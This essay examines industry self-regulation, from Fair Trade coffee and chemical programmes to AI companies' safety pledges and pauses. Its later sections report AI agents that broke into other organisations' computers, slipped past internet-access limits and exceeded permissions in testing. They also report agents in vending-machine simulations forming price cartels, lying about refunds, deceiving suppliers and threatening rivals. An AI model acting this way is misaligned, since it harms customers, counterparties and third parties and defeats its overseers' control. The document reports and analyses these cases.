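Shared fate gave chemical and nuclear companies a reason to set up their programmes, but a weaker reason to follow them. Suppose a company spends $1 million cleaning up a plant, and the improvement in the industry's reputation is worth $3 million, divided equally among 150 companies. The company gains $20,000. If it had 40% of the industry's sales and gained in proportion, it would receive $1.2 million and might pay for the clean-up alone. King and Lenox use similar reasoning to explain why a company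 as large as Du Pont would join Responsible Care even if others did not do their part.

INPO turned some of this shared loss into a personal or financial one through its meetings of chief executives and its influence on insurance premiums. It also relied on the state. The companies shared a fate partly because they feared that the government would close or restrict every plant after an accident, and the law requires them to help pay for each other's accidents.

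A group also needs to know whom it is dealing with and what they have done. The diamond dealers learned this through introductions, family names and gossip. Nuclear operators cannot hide who they are, because they need a government licence to run a reactor. The chemical companies were well known too, but outsiders could compare their emissions only because the law required plants to report them.

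Exclusion works only if members are much worse off outside. The diamond club could threaten a dealer's livelihood by warning others about him. A chemical maker that left Responsible Care could still sell its products, just as an AI company that abandons a voluntary pledge can still sell its models. Leaving INPO would be more serious for a nuclear operator, mainly because of insurers and the NRC. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need impartial checks and rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. The diamond dealers managed without much help from the state because they could recognise a cheat, refuse to deal with him and make sure others did the same.

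## Ethical labels: customers as enforcers

A diamond dealer who receives a bad cheque soon knows who cheated him, but a shopper cannot tell from a coffee whether children picked it or whether the farmer earned a living. Economists call such features credence attributes because buyers cannot check them even after using the product. Buyers can judge taste for themselves, and someone who dislikes a coffee can buy another brand.

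Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, describe how a company that pays for better working conditions can lose out to a rival that advertises the same conditions without paying for them. Customers who would gladly pay more cannot tell the two apart, so the rival, which has lower costs, may drive the first company out of the market. An independent body can help by checking producers and letting only those that pass use its label.

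Fair Trade, which a group of humanitarian organisations set up, is probably the best-known of these labels. Its importers must pay farmers a minimum price, or the market price if that is higher, plus a premium for community projects. The rules also forbid child labour and restrict dangerous farm chemicals. Farmers generally have to run small family farms and belong to a cooperative that votes on how to use the premium.

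In a 2006 survey, over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for Fair Trade coffee. Yet in 2011 Americans spent less than $5 per person on Fair Trade goods of all kinds. *The Socially Conscious Consumer?* (Hainmueller and Hiscox, 2015) describes the same gap for clothes and other goods made without sweatshop labour. Some people may give the answer that sounds best, and others may never see a labelled product where they shop.

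### Coffee in 26 American stores

In 2008 and 2009, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira ran two experiments on shoppers' real purchases in 26 stores of a grocery chain in New England. They used the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, both of which customers scooped from bins.

Before the first experiment, the researchers removed the other references to Fair Trade from the bins. Half of the stores then put a Fair Trade label on both bins for four weeks. The other half used a label of the same size and colour that showed only the supplier's brand, to control for the attention that any new label might attract. The stores then swapped labels for another four weeks.

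The Fair Trade label raised combined sales of the two coffees by about 10%. Sales of the blend rose by 13% and sales of the French roast by 8%, although the French roast estimate is less certain. Part of the increase replaced sales of a similar dark roast without the label, which fell by 9%.

In the second experiment, the stores raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound for four weeks, with a label that read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" At other times they charged the usual price, with a label that asked shoppers to support Fair Trade.

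Sales of the French roast hardly changed, though a fall of up to 13% would also fit the data. The chain's earlier sales suggest that without the label, an 8% price increase would have cut sales by about a third. Sales of the blend fell by 30%, roughly as they would have without the label. Some of its buyers probably moved to a Colombian coffee that still cost $10.99.

The extra dollar would therefore have earned each store about $17 a week on the French roast. On the blend, it would have lost money for any store already making more than about $2.30 a pound, because the lost sales would have outweighed the higher margin.

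But a shop doesn't need to charge an extra dollar to pay for Fair Trade. The farmers' premium was then 10 cents a pound, less than 1% of the shelf price, and before the experiment the chain charged the same for these coffees as for similar uncertified ones, as other American coffee sellers commonly did. A 10% increase in sales can easily cover a cost that small, so customers can support a cheap standard without paying more. The French roast result suggests that some customers would also pay for a more expensive standard, but buyers of the blend would not.

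### Markets in the laboratory

*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015), which Dewatripont and Tirole cite, used a laboratory market, where researchers can change the number of competing sellers more easily than in a shop. The cheaper product harmed a third person who took no part in the trade, and both buyers and sellers could choose a more expensive one that reduced the harm.

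Many of the Swiss participants kept avoiding the harmful product, and buyers paid more for the responsible one. Responsible trade generally continued when competition increased, and it also continued when the researchers gave buyers less information.

The researchers also ran the market in China, where the harmful product was significantly more common, even though Chinese and Swiss participants had shown similar concern for others outside the market. A standard that lasts in one country's shops may therefore not last in another's. In both countries, participants showed less concern for others when buying than when making a comparable choice on their own.

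FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a database of replications, records one successful replication, by a team that again included Bartling. The team also found that it made little difference whether the harm fell heavily on one person or lightly on many. This is encouraging for pollution standards, because pollution usually does a little harm to many people.

When Bartling, Valero and Weber gave buyers in a laboratory market more money, responsible products made up a larger share of their purchases, as Shleifer would have expected. The coffee experiment does not clearly confirm this, because Hainmueller and colleagues found no consistent difference between stores in richer and poorer areas in how shoppers responded to the higher prices.

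In the laboratory markets, the experimenter controls what sellers can claim about their products, whereas a coffee company can print what it likes on a packet unless somebody stops it.

### Why the farmer may not get the premium

Even when shoppers pay extra and traders follow the rules, farmers may gain little. de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, explain that this is because any cooperative that meets the standard can join, and Fair Trade sets no limit on how much coffee it certifies. Certified farmers have the right to sell their crop at the Fair Trade price, but they still have to find buyers at that price, and they sell whatever is left on the ordinary market.

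If s is the share of certified coffee that finds a Fair Trade buyer, ρ the premium, f the minimum price, p the market price and c the cost of certification per pound, a farmer's gain per certified pound is

B = s × (ρ + max(0, f − p)) − c.

Suppose the market price is 100 cents a pound, the Fair Trade minimum is 125 and the premium is 10. Fair Trade coffee then sells for 35 cents above the market price. If a cooperative sells a fifth of its certified crop as Fair Trade, it gains an average of 7 cents on every pound it certifies. Certification costs 3 cents a pound, so it keeps 4. Other cooperatives then join, but shoppers don't buy any more Fair Trade coffee, so each cooperative sells a smaller share of its crop that way. If they expect these prices to last, cooperatives will keep joining until each sells about 9% of its crop as Fair Trade and gains nothing. If the market price then rises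 above 125 cents, Fair Trade coffee earns only the 10-cent premium, and the cooperatives lose about 2 cents on every pound they certify.

De Janvry and colleagues tested this with the records of a Central American association that bought coffee from about 100 cooperatives each year from 1997 to 2009. The association sometimes sold part of a delivery as Fair Trade and part on the ordinary market, so the researchers could compare prices for identical beans. It could legally sell all its coffee as Fair Trade but found Fair Trade buyers for only an eighth to a quarter of it.

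Between 2001 and 2003, when coffee prices collapsed, the market price was 61 cents a pound and the Fair Trade price was about 60 cents higher. The association sold so little at the Fair Trade price that its cooperatives gained only 10.4 cents a pound on average. Over the whole period, the median Guatemalan grower gained $20–50 a year, or 4–10% of his coffee income. From 2005 to 2009, when market prices were above the minimum, the cooperatives appear to have lost money on certification. The researchers concluded that most of the premium had gone to the certifiers.

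Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022) found clearer gains in Costa Rica. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* followed every coffee mill in the country from 1999 to 2014. When the market price fell below the Fair Trade minimum, certified mills sold more coffee at higher prices, and certification made them less likely to close. Many of the cooperatives the researchers interviewed had turned to Fair Trade because they were having trouble selling their coffee, so a simple comparison of certified mills with others might make the scheme look worse than it is. To avoid this, the researchers looked at how each mill's results changed as the gap between the market price and the Fair Trade minimum widened and narrowed.

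They also compared household incomes in districts with more and less certified coffee.

| Group | Share of coffee workers | Change in income, from no certification to the average level |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owners and other skilled growers | 33% | 2.2% higher |
| Pickers and other unskilled workers | 61% | No detectable change |
| Intermediaries, who transport, store and sell coffee | 6% | 2.6% lower |

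Intermediaries earned about 40% more than farm owners, so the scheme moved some money from richer people to poorer ones. But it had no measurable benefit for the pickers, who were the poorest. The researchers also found no improvement in school enrolment, although Costa Rican cooperatives often spend the premium on schools and scholarships.

The two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Dragusanu and colleagues estimated that farmers sold only 11% of eligible coffee as Fair Trade, and both teams found that the scheme was most useful when prices were low. They disagree mainly about whether farmers still gain after paying for certification. The Costa Rican estimates of household income suggest that farm owners, at least, do, although those data end in 2009 and cover only short-term effects.

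Free entry therefore weakens the link between what customers pay and what producers can afford. A famous brand can pay for a standard out of the extra profit its name earns, because rivals cannot use that name. But a cooperative shares the Fair Trade name with every other cooperative that qualifies, and as more of them join, each has less extra income to spend on meeting the standard.

### The law behind the label

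Shoppers did very little of this policing. The non-profit organisations behind Fair Trade own its trademark and license it to traders. They inspect farms, examine contracts and monitor the coffee from farm to shop. If a roaster uses the logo without a licence, the owner can sue. Without trademark law, the roaster could copy the logo at almost no cost.

American law also puts duties on the owner of a certification mark, which can lose its registration if it does not control who uses the mark, or if it unfairly refuses to certify someone who meets the standard. The second duty would make it hard to protect farmers' incomes by closing the scheme to newcomers.

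The inspectors have a financial incentive to approve farms. Producers have paid for their own certification since 2004, and local certifiers earn a fee for each certificate they issue, much as New York's garages earned money from the drivers whose cars they tested. De Janvry and colleagues found little evidence that certifiers approved farms improperly, but the fees did encourage them to certify far more coffee than anyone would buy.

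A seller can avoid the trademark by describing a product as "ethically sourced" or "eco-friendly" in its own words. The customer then depends on laws against false advertising. In the United States, a competitor that loses sales because of a false claim can sue without waiting for a regulator, but it must prove the claim is false.

### European rules on green claims

The European Union considered stricter rules because so many environmental claims were unreliable. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a study found that more than half of them were vague or misleading and about 40% had no basis. In March 2023 the European Commission proposed a Green Claims Directive, which would have required companies to support claims such as "climate neutral" with scientific evidence, verified by an independent body.

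On 20 June 2025, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, even though the European Parliament and the member governments were close to agreeing on a final text. Three political groups in the Parliament had just written to ask for the withdrawal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces that it intends to withdraw its proposal*. The largest of them, the European People's Party, called the procedures "overly complex", according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025).

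The Commission said it objected because member governments wanted the rules to cover 30 million very small businesses. Hogan Lovells' *On hold EU pulls the plug on Green Claims Directive* reports that Poland, which was negotiating for the governments, then suspended the talks, and Italy withdrew its support. According to Fashion Dive, Sandro Gozi, one of the Parliament's two negotiators, told reporters he did not understand the decision, since the Parliament already agreed that very small businesses should be exempt.

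The Commission had still not formally withdrawn the proposal in October 2025, when it listed the proposal as pending in its 2026 work programme, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*.

Europe still has other rules against misleading claims. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive remains in force, and Packaging Gateway's *EU green claims law shelved amid political backlash* notes that another directive, adopted in February 2024, prohibits vague or unsupported environmental claims. That directive, which was due to apply from 27 September 2026, also bans sustainability labels that are not backed by a certification scheme or a public authority.

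The main difference is that the abandoned proposal would have required a company to get its evidence checked before it advertised. Under the remaining rules, a company can usually publish a specific claim first, and an authority, competitor or consumer group then has to notice and challenge it. Because most products carry environmental claims, authorities can examine only some of the claims, which lowers the expected penalty for a misleading one.

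### What customers cannot punish

Customers can punish a seller only after somebody has discovered the breach, and Volkswagen lost sales after engineers and regulators had exposed it. A label can also satisfy customers without doing what they expect. People who buy Fair Trade coffee may well think they are helping the pickers, and nothing on the packet would show them that the pickers' incomes haven't changed.

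Customers must also care enough to change what they buy. Buyers of the blend saw the same label as buyers of the French roast, but they would not pay an extra dollar for it. Buyers may even gain from a breach, as many European car buyers did when carmakers gamed the test and charged less.

The penalty for breaking the rules is often small. A grower who loses Fair Trade certification can still sell his coffee on the ordinary market, so he loses only about what certification earned him. If that is $20–50 a year for a typical Guatemalan grower, one who would save $60 a year by breaking the rules would still gain even if inspectors were certain to catch him. His neighbours may be stricter than the inspectors, since the certificate belongs to the cooperative and his breach could cost all of them their premium.

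Larger companies have more to lose, and customers have the most power over a company that needs their continued goodwill. That may include companies that sell AI services, and it would include an unaligned AI that earned its money from customers who could see what it was doing and go elsewhere. If the AI had stolen its money, or already owned enough computers to do without customers, a boycott would not hurt it.

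## AI companies: safety pledges among rivals

Customers of AI companies usually have no guide to how safe the systems are, not even an imperfect one like the labels on coffee. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all at OpenAI at the time, examined the pressures from customers, courts and regulators that normally make companies invest in safe products. They thought each pressure was weaker for AI than for most other products.

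Customers pay less for products they know to be dangerous and avoid companies with a bad record. But few buyers can judge the safety of a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, because even its developers cannot fully explain its decisions. Buyers could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but that would be too late if an accident were catastrophic.

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but much of the harm from AI may fall on people who never bought the product, or spread so widely that nobody can trace it to one company. A large enough disaster could also cost more than even a rich company and its insurers could pay, making the company judgment-proof. Regulators have to understand the technology before they can write good rules for it, and companies can move to countries with looser rules.

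Drug companies also gain a lot from being first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They acknowledged that the race in AI may be less intense than they assumed. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research, and some studies find that they often do better than pioneers.

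### How much a company has to trust its rivals

Askell and colleagues described the choice between careful and careless development with a simple game. Let p be the probability, in a company's estimate, that its rival will be careful. The company receives a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only its rival is careful, and d if neither is. It does better to be careful if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

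Suppose a is 10, b is 2, c is 8 and d is 4. The company will then be careful only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. Raising p, a or b, or lowering c or d, makes care more attractive. For example, an expected penalty of 2 for carelessness would lower c to 6 and d to 2. The company would then be careful if it thought there was any chance that its rival would be.

A company can also protect itself by promising to be careful only while its rivals are. If this raises b from 2 to 3, because the company can relax its standard soon after a rival does, the company need only believe that the rival has at least a one-in-three chance of being careful. A conditional promise is therefore easier to make, but it stops protecting the public when a rival behaves badly, which may be when the public needs protection most.

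Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the game leaves out some difficulties. Companies can be careless without meaning to be, and they may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping its word. On the other hand, companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheats. A sudden leap in AI would remove this advantage, because the company that made it might never need its rivals' cooperation again.

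### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that could open up new routes to severe harm is "Critical" and needs safeguards while OpenAI is developing it.

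The same update, in April 2025, allowed OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it was responding to changes in what other developers were releasing. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

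Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. An internal group of safety managers reviews the safeguards, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 70% and still block more than the rival. It might also argue, much as arms dealers do, that this adds little risk because anyone with a dangerous request could already go to the rival. This excuse is stronger if the rival's model is just as good and free to use, and weaker if OpenAI's customers would not bother to switch.

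### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did.

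Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with a list of safeguards Anthropic plans to use regardless of what its rivals do, and a list of stronger safeguards it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

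In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, and passing them did not prove that the risk was high. The United States government had become more interested in economic growth and competition than in safety. Some safeguards were also more than any one company could provide. RAND, a research institute, had judged that protecting a model against theft by the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

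The old commitment was weaker than it looked. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, describe its history in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. The next version also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. The broader exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct the impression that the promise was binding.

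The biggest change in 2026 was therefore in the starting point. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. In the game above, a company that doubts its rivals will be careful is less likely to be careful under the new rule, because it can keep the lower standard without having to justify it.

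They also said that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that the risk is too high and carry on. Every three to six months it has to publish a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund thought that openness about the policy's limits was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and pointed out that Anthropic still largely reports on itself.

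Other critics were harsher. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He added that the company had already changed some of its requirements when they became inconvenient.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. In May 2025 it had introduced protections against chemical and biological misuse, including programs that block dangerous questions and answers, at what it said was a reasonable cost. The requirements it dropped were mostly for future models and would have been much more expensive. Many coffee buyers likewise supported a cheap standard but not an expensive one.

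There is also evidence that companies copy good conduct. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and by March 2026 eleven other companies had adopted them, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic now promises to try to match any rival whose safeguards are more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost. Such promises are useful only if safety staff can influence what the company does. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that competition at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft can deprive ethics reviews of influence without ending them. He relied on company documents, public statements and news reports, which cannot show that competition was the cause.

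Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two of the leading AI companies slowed down while their rivals kept going. This would not have happened if companies simply raced to the bottom.

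On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI added in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

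OpenAI and Anthropic acted after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models about a month before it described its pause. The pauses therefore followed public exposure and would have been hard to avoid. They were also brief, and OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

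In late September OpenAI went further and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web browsers. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

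A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described OpenAI's decision to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This is better evidence of restraint than the August pause, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem and the company gave up a release while its rivals remained free to make theirs. But the decision also served OpenAI's interests, since customers don't want an agent that breaks into other people's computers, and after July the company could expect serious consequences if another one did. Chemical companies had a similar interest in preventing explosions at their own plants.

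Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more general proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on how fast to proceed, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

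No law required Anthropic's offer, and its closest rival quickly matched it, as the hopeful version of the cooperation argument predicts. But evaluators are a much smaller burden than falling behind, and Amodei left the slowdown itself to be agreed with others. Anthropic's policy similarly separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to everyone. Amodei also wrote at a time of unusual scrutiny, when both companies' break-ins were public, a senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry.

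Three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company that has just had to slow down gains more from a rule that also slows its rivals. American exporters wanted the bribery ban extended to their competitors for similar reasons.

### State laws, European powers and the White House accord

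California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, already requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

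The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed some of the Act's other requirements, those for high-risk uses of AI, until December 2027 and August 2028.

The size of the fine matters because delays are expensive. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could save $50 million by skipping a month of safety tests. A single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if California were certain to catch it. The largest European fine would be $600 million, so skipping the tests would lose money on average if the chance of paying it were more than about 8%. A company can learn that chance only by watching what the Commission does, and by early October 2026 the Commission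 had held these powers for only two months.

Voluntary pledges helped to shape these laws. Anthropic counts the requirements in California, New York and Europe to publish a safety framework among the successes of its policy. Such a requirement applies even to companies that would never have made a pledge, so a standard can spread from a few careful companies to their rivals. But a company that writes its own framework largely chooses the standard it must meet, as chemical makers did when they set their own targets under Responsible Care.

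Companies have also separated the documents they write for regulators from their voluntary promises. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with Californian and European requirements, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. This separation makes it clearer which promises the law requires, but it may also make it easier for a company to weaken its voluntary ones without changing what it has told regulators.

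The American federal government has relied on persuasion. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. Five days later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

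The accord resembles Responsible Care more than the nuclear operators' institute, which had a government regulator behind it. Askell and colleagues drew the same contrast in 2019, when they looked for examples the AI industry might follow. An AI company that breaks the accord might fear an angry president or a new law. But Trump had rejected new guardrails on AI only two weeks before he signed the accord.

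### A race between safe and unsafe companies

Private firms could also do the policing. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments set the results AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure they do. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods under government supervision. Clark and Hadfield hoped this would attract the money and technical skill that public agencies lack.

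Whether regulation would work depends on what the regulators earn. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a race between AI companies. A company that skips safety work develops its system faster and usually wins, but it risks a disaster that destroys its winnings. If a regulator catches the company and slows it down, a safe rival has a chance to overtake it.

In the main example, skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast and brings a 60% risk of disaster. A safe winner earns 100 per unit of time. An unsafe winner earns 150 because it finishes sooner, but it avoids disaster only 40% of the time, so it averages 60. A good regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies and slows them to half the safe speed. The table shows what these figures imply for a company, ignoring the small direct cost of safety work.

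| Company | Rival | Earnings with no effective regulator | Earnings with a good regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 50 | 50 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 40 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60 | 44 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30 | At most 25 |

Without an effective regulator, a company earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were safe. An effective regulator reverses this, so that a company earns more by being safe whatever its rival does. With these figures, companies that copy their more successful competitors will tend to become safe once the regulator catches about 40% of the unsafe ones.

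The risk of disaster and the advantage of speed determine whether a regulator is needed. If skipping safety makes a company s times as fast, the companies together earn more by choosing safety when the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s. Without a regulator, they tend to choose safety only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). Bova and colleagues print both conditions the wrong way round, but these versions follow from their payoffs and fit their example.

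| Speed from skipping safety | Safety is better for the companies together above this risk | Unregulated companies tend to choose safety above this risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 9% | 70% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 33% | 78% |
| 4 times as fast | 75% | 92% |

Between the two risk levels, companies race even though they would all be better off being safe. Below the lower level, slowing them down counts as overregulation in the model. That is a strange way to judge a 70% chance of disaster, and it comes from assuming that a disaster harms only the company that caused it. When Bova and colleagues added harm to other people, the case for regulation became much stronger, but the companies behaved the same way because that harm does not fall on them.

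A good regulator has to invest in staff and tests, and some companies will be safe only when they can see that their regulator has done so. These conditionally safe companies can defeat a scheme in which the government pays regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Suppose a good regulator loses 1 per company on its investment, while a poor one catches nobody and breaks even. The conditional companies behave safely under a good regulator, so it earns no bounties from them and still loses 1 on each. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

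Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back if it misses an unsafe company. If the payment is 1.2, a good regulator facing conditional companies earns 0.2, while a poor one loses its payment and earns nothing. Safe conduct then prevails in most cases where companies would otherwise race, although some regulators still grow complacent and allow unsafe conduct to return.

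If companies would be unsafe whatever the regulator did, even a good regulator would lose money, because it would miss many unsafe companies and have to return the payments. Regulators would then stop investing. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage over a government regulator, which would keep punishing companies when the risk was too low to justify it. But it would be a weakness if enormous rewards for winning made companies unsafe and other people would suffer from a disaster.

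The scheme also depends on the government finding out what the regulators missed, so the government still needs its own experts. Bova and colleagues expect that, if the market sets the price, companies will pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably, much as New York's drivers rewarded lenient garages. Clark and Hadfield drew a similar warning from the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and from the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. In the model, a company must have a regulator and cannot avoid being slowed down if caught, whereas an AI company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

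## AI agents in simulated markets, with and without enforcement

Bova and colleagues had to assume how competitors would react to a regulator. Other researchers observe the reactions of AI agents, which are AI systems that take many steps with little human direction. They put the agents in charge of competing businesses in simulated markets, some with no enforcer and others with one that detects and penalises misconduct.

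### Vending machines without a referee

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, runs a test called Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes suppliers that try to exploit the agent. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, only the final bank balance counts towards the score. The instructions tell the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

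In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several agents run vending machines in the same place. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know that their rivals are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. An agent can report a rival's unfair behaviour to the management, which does not intervene.

In these tests, the earlier Anthropic models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that the next model, Opus 4.8, still fixed prices, though less often, and did none of the other things. Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 considered in its written reasoning whether a rival might report it. It decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, then joined and raised the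 prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the old behaviour. Fable 5, also from Anthropic, falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could control his prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

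Because five runs is a small sample, Andon Labs also compared the two Anthropic models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the models were equally inclined to collude, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent its rivals about six times as many emails, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but each of its emails was also more than twice as likely to be about coordination as one from Opus 4.8.

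The July contest was between Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest drink. If 300 customers divide equally between three machines charging $2.15, each machine makes a profit of $65. If they all go to the machine charging $2.14, it makes $192 and the others make nothing until they cut their prices too.

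| Model | Conduct in the Arena | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Joined cartels and threatened members who cut prices | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Fable 5 (June) | Proposed every cartel | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it | First, with about $7,400 |
| Opus 5 (July) | Colluded with rivals | Second, with about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Agreed to the minimum price | Third, with about $3,200 |

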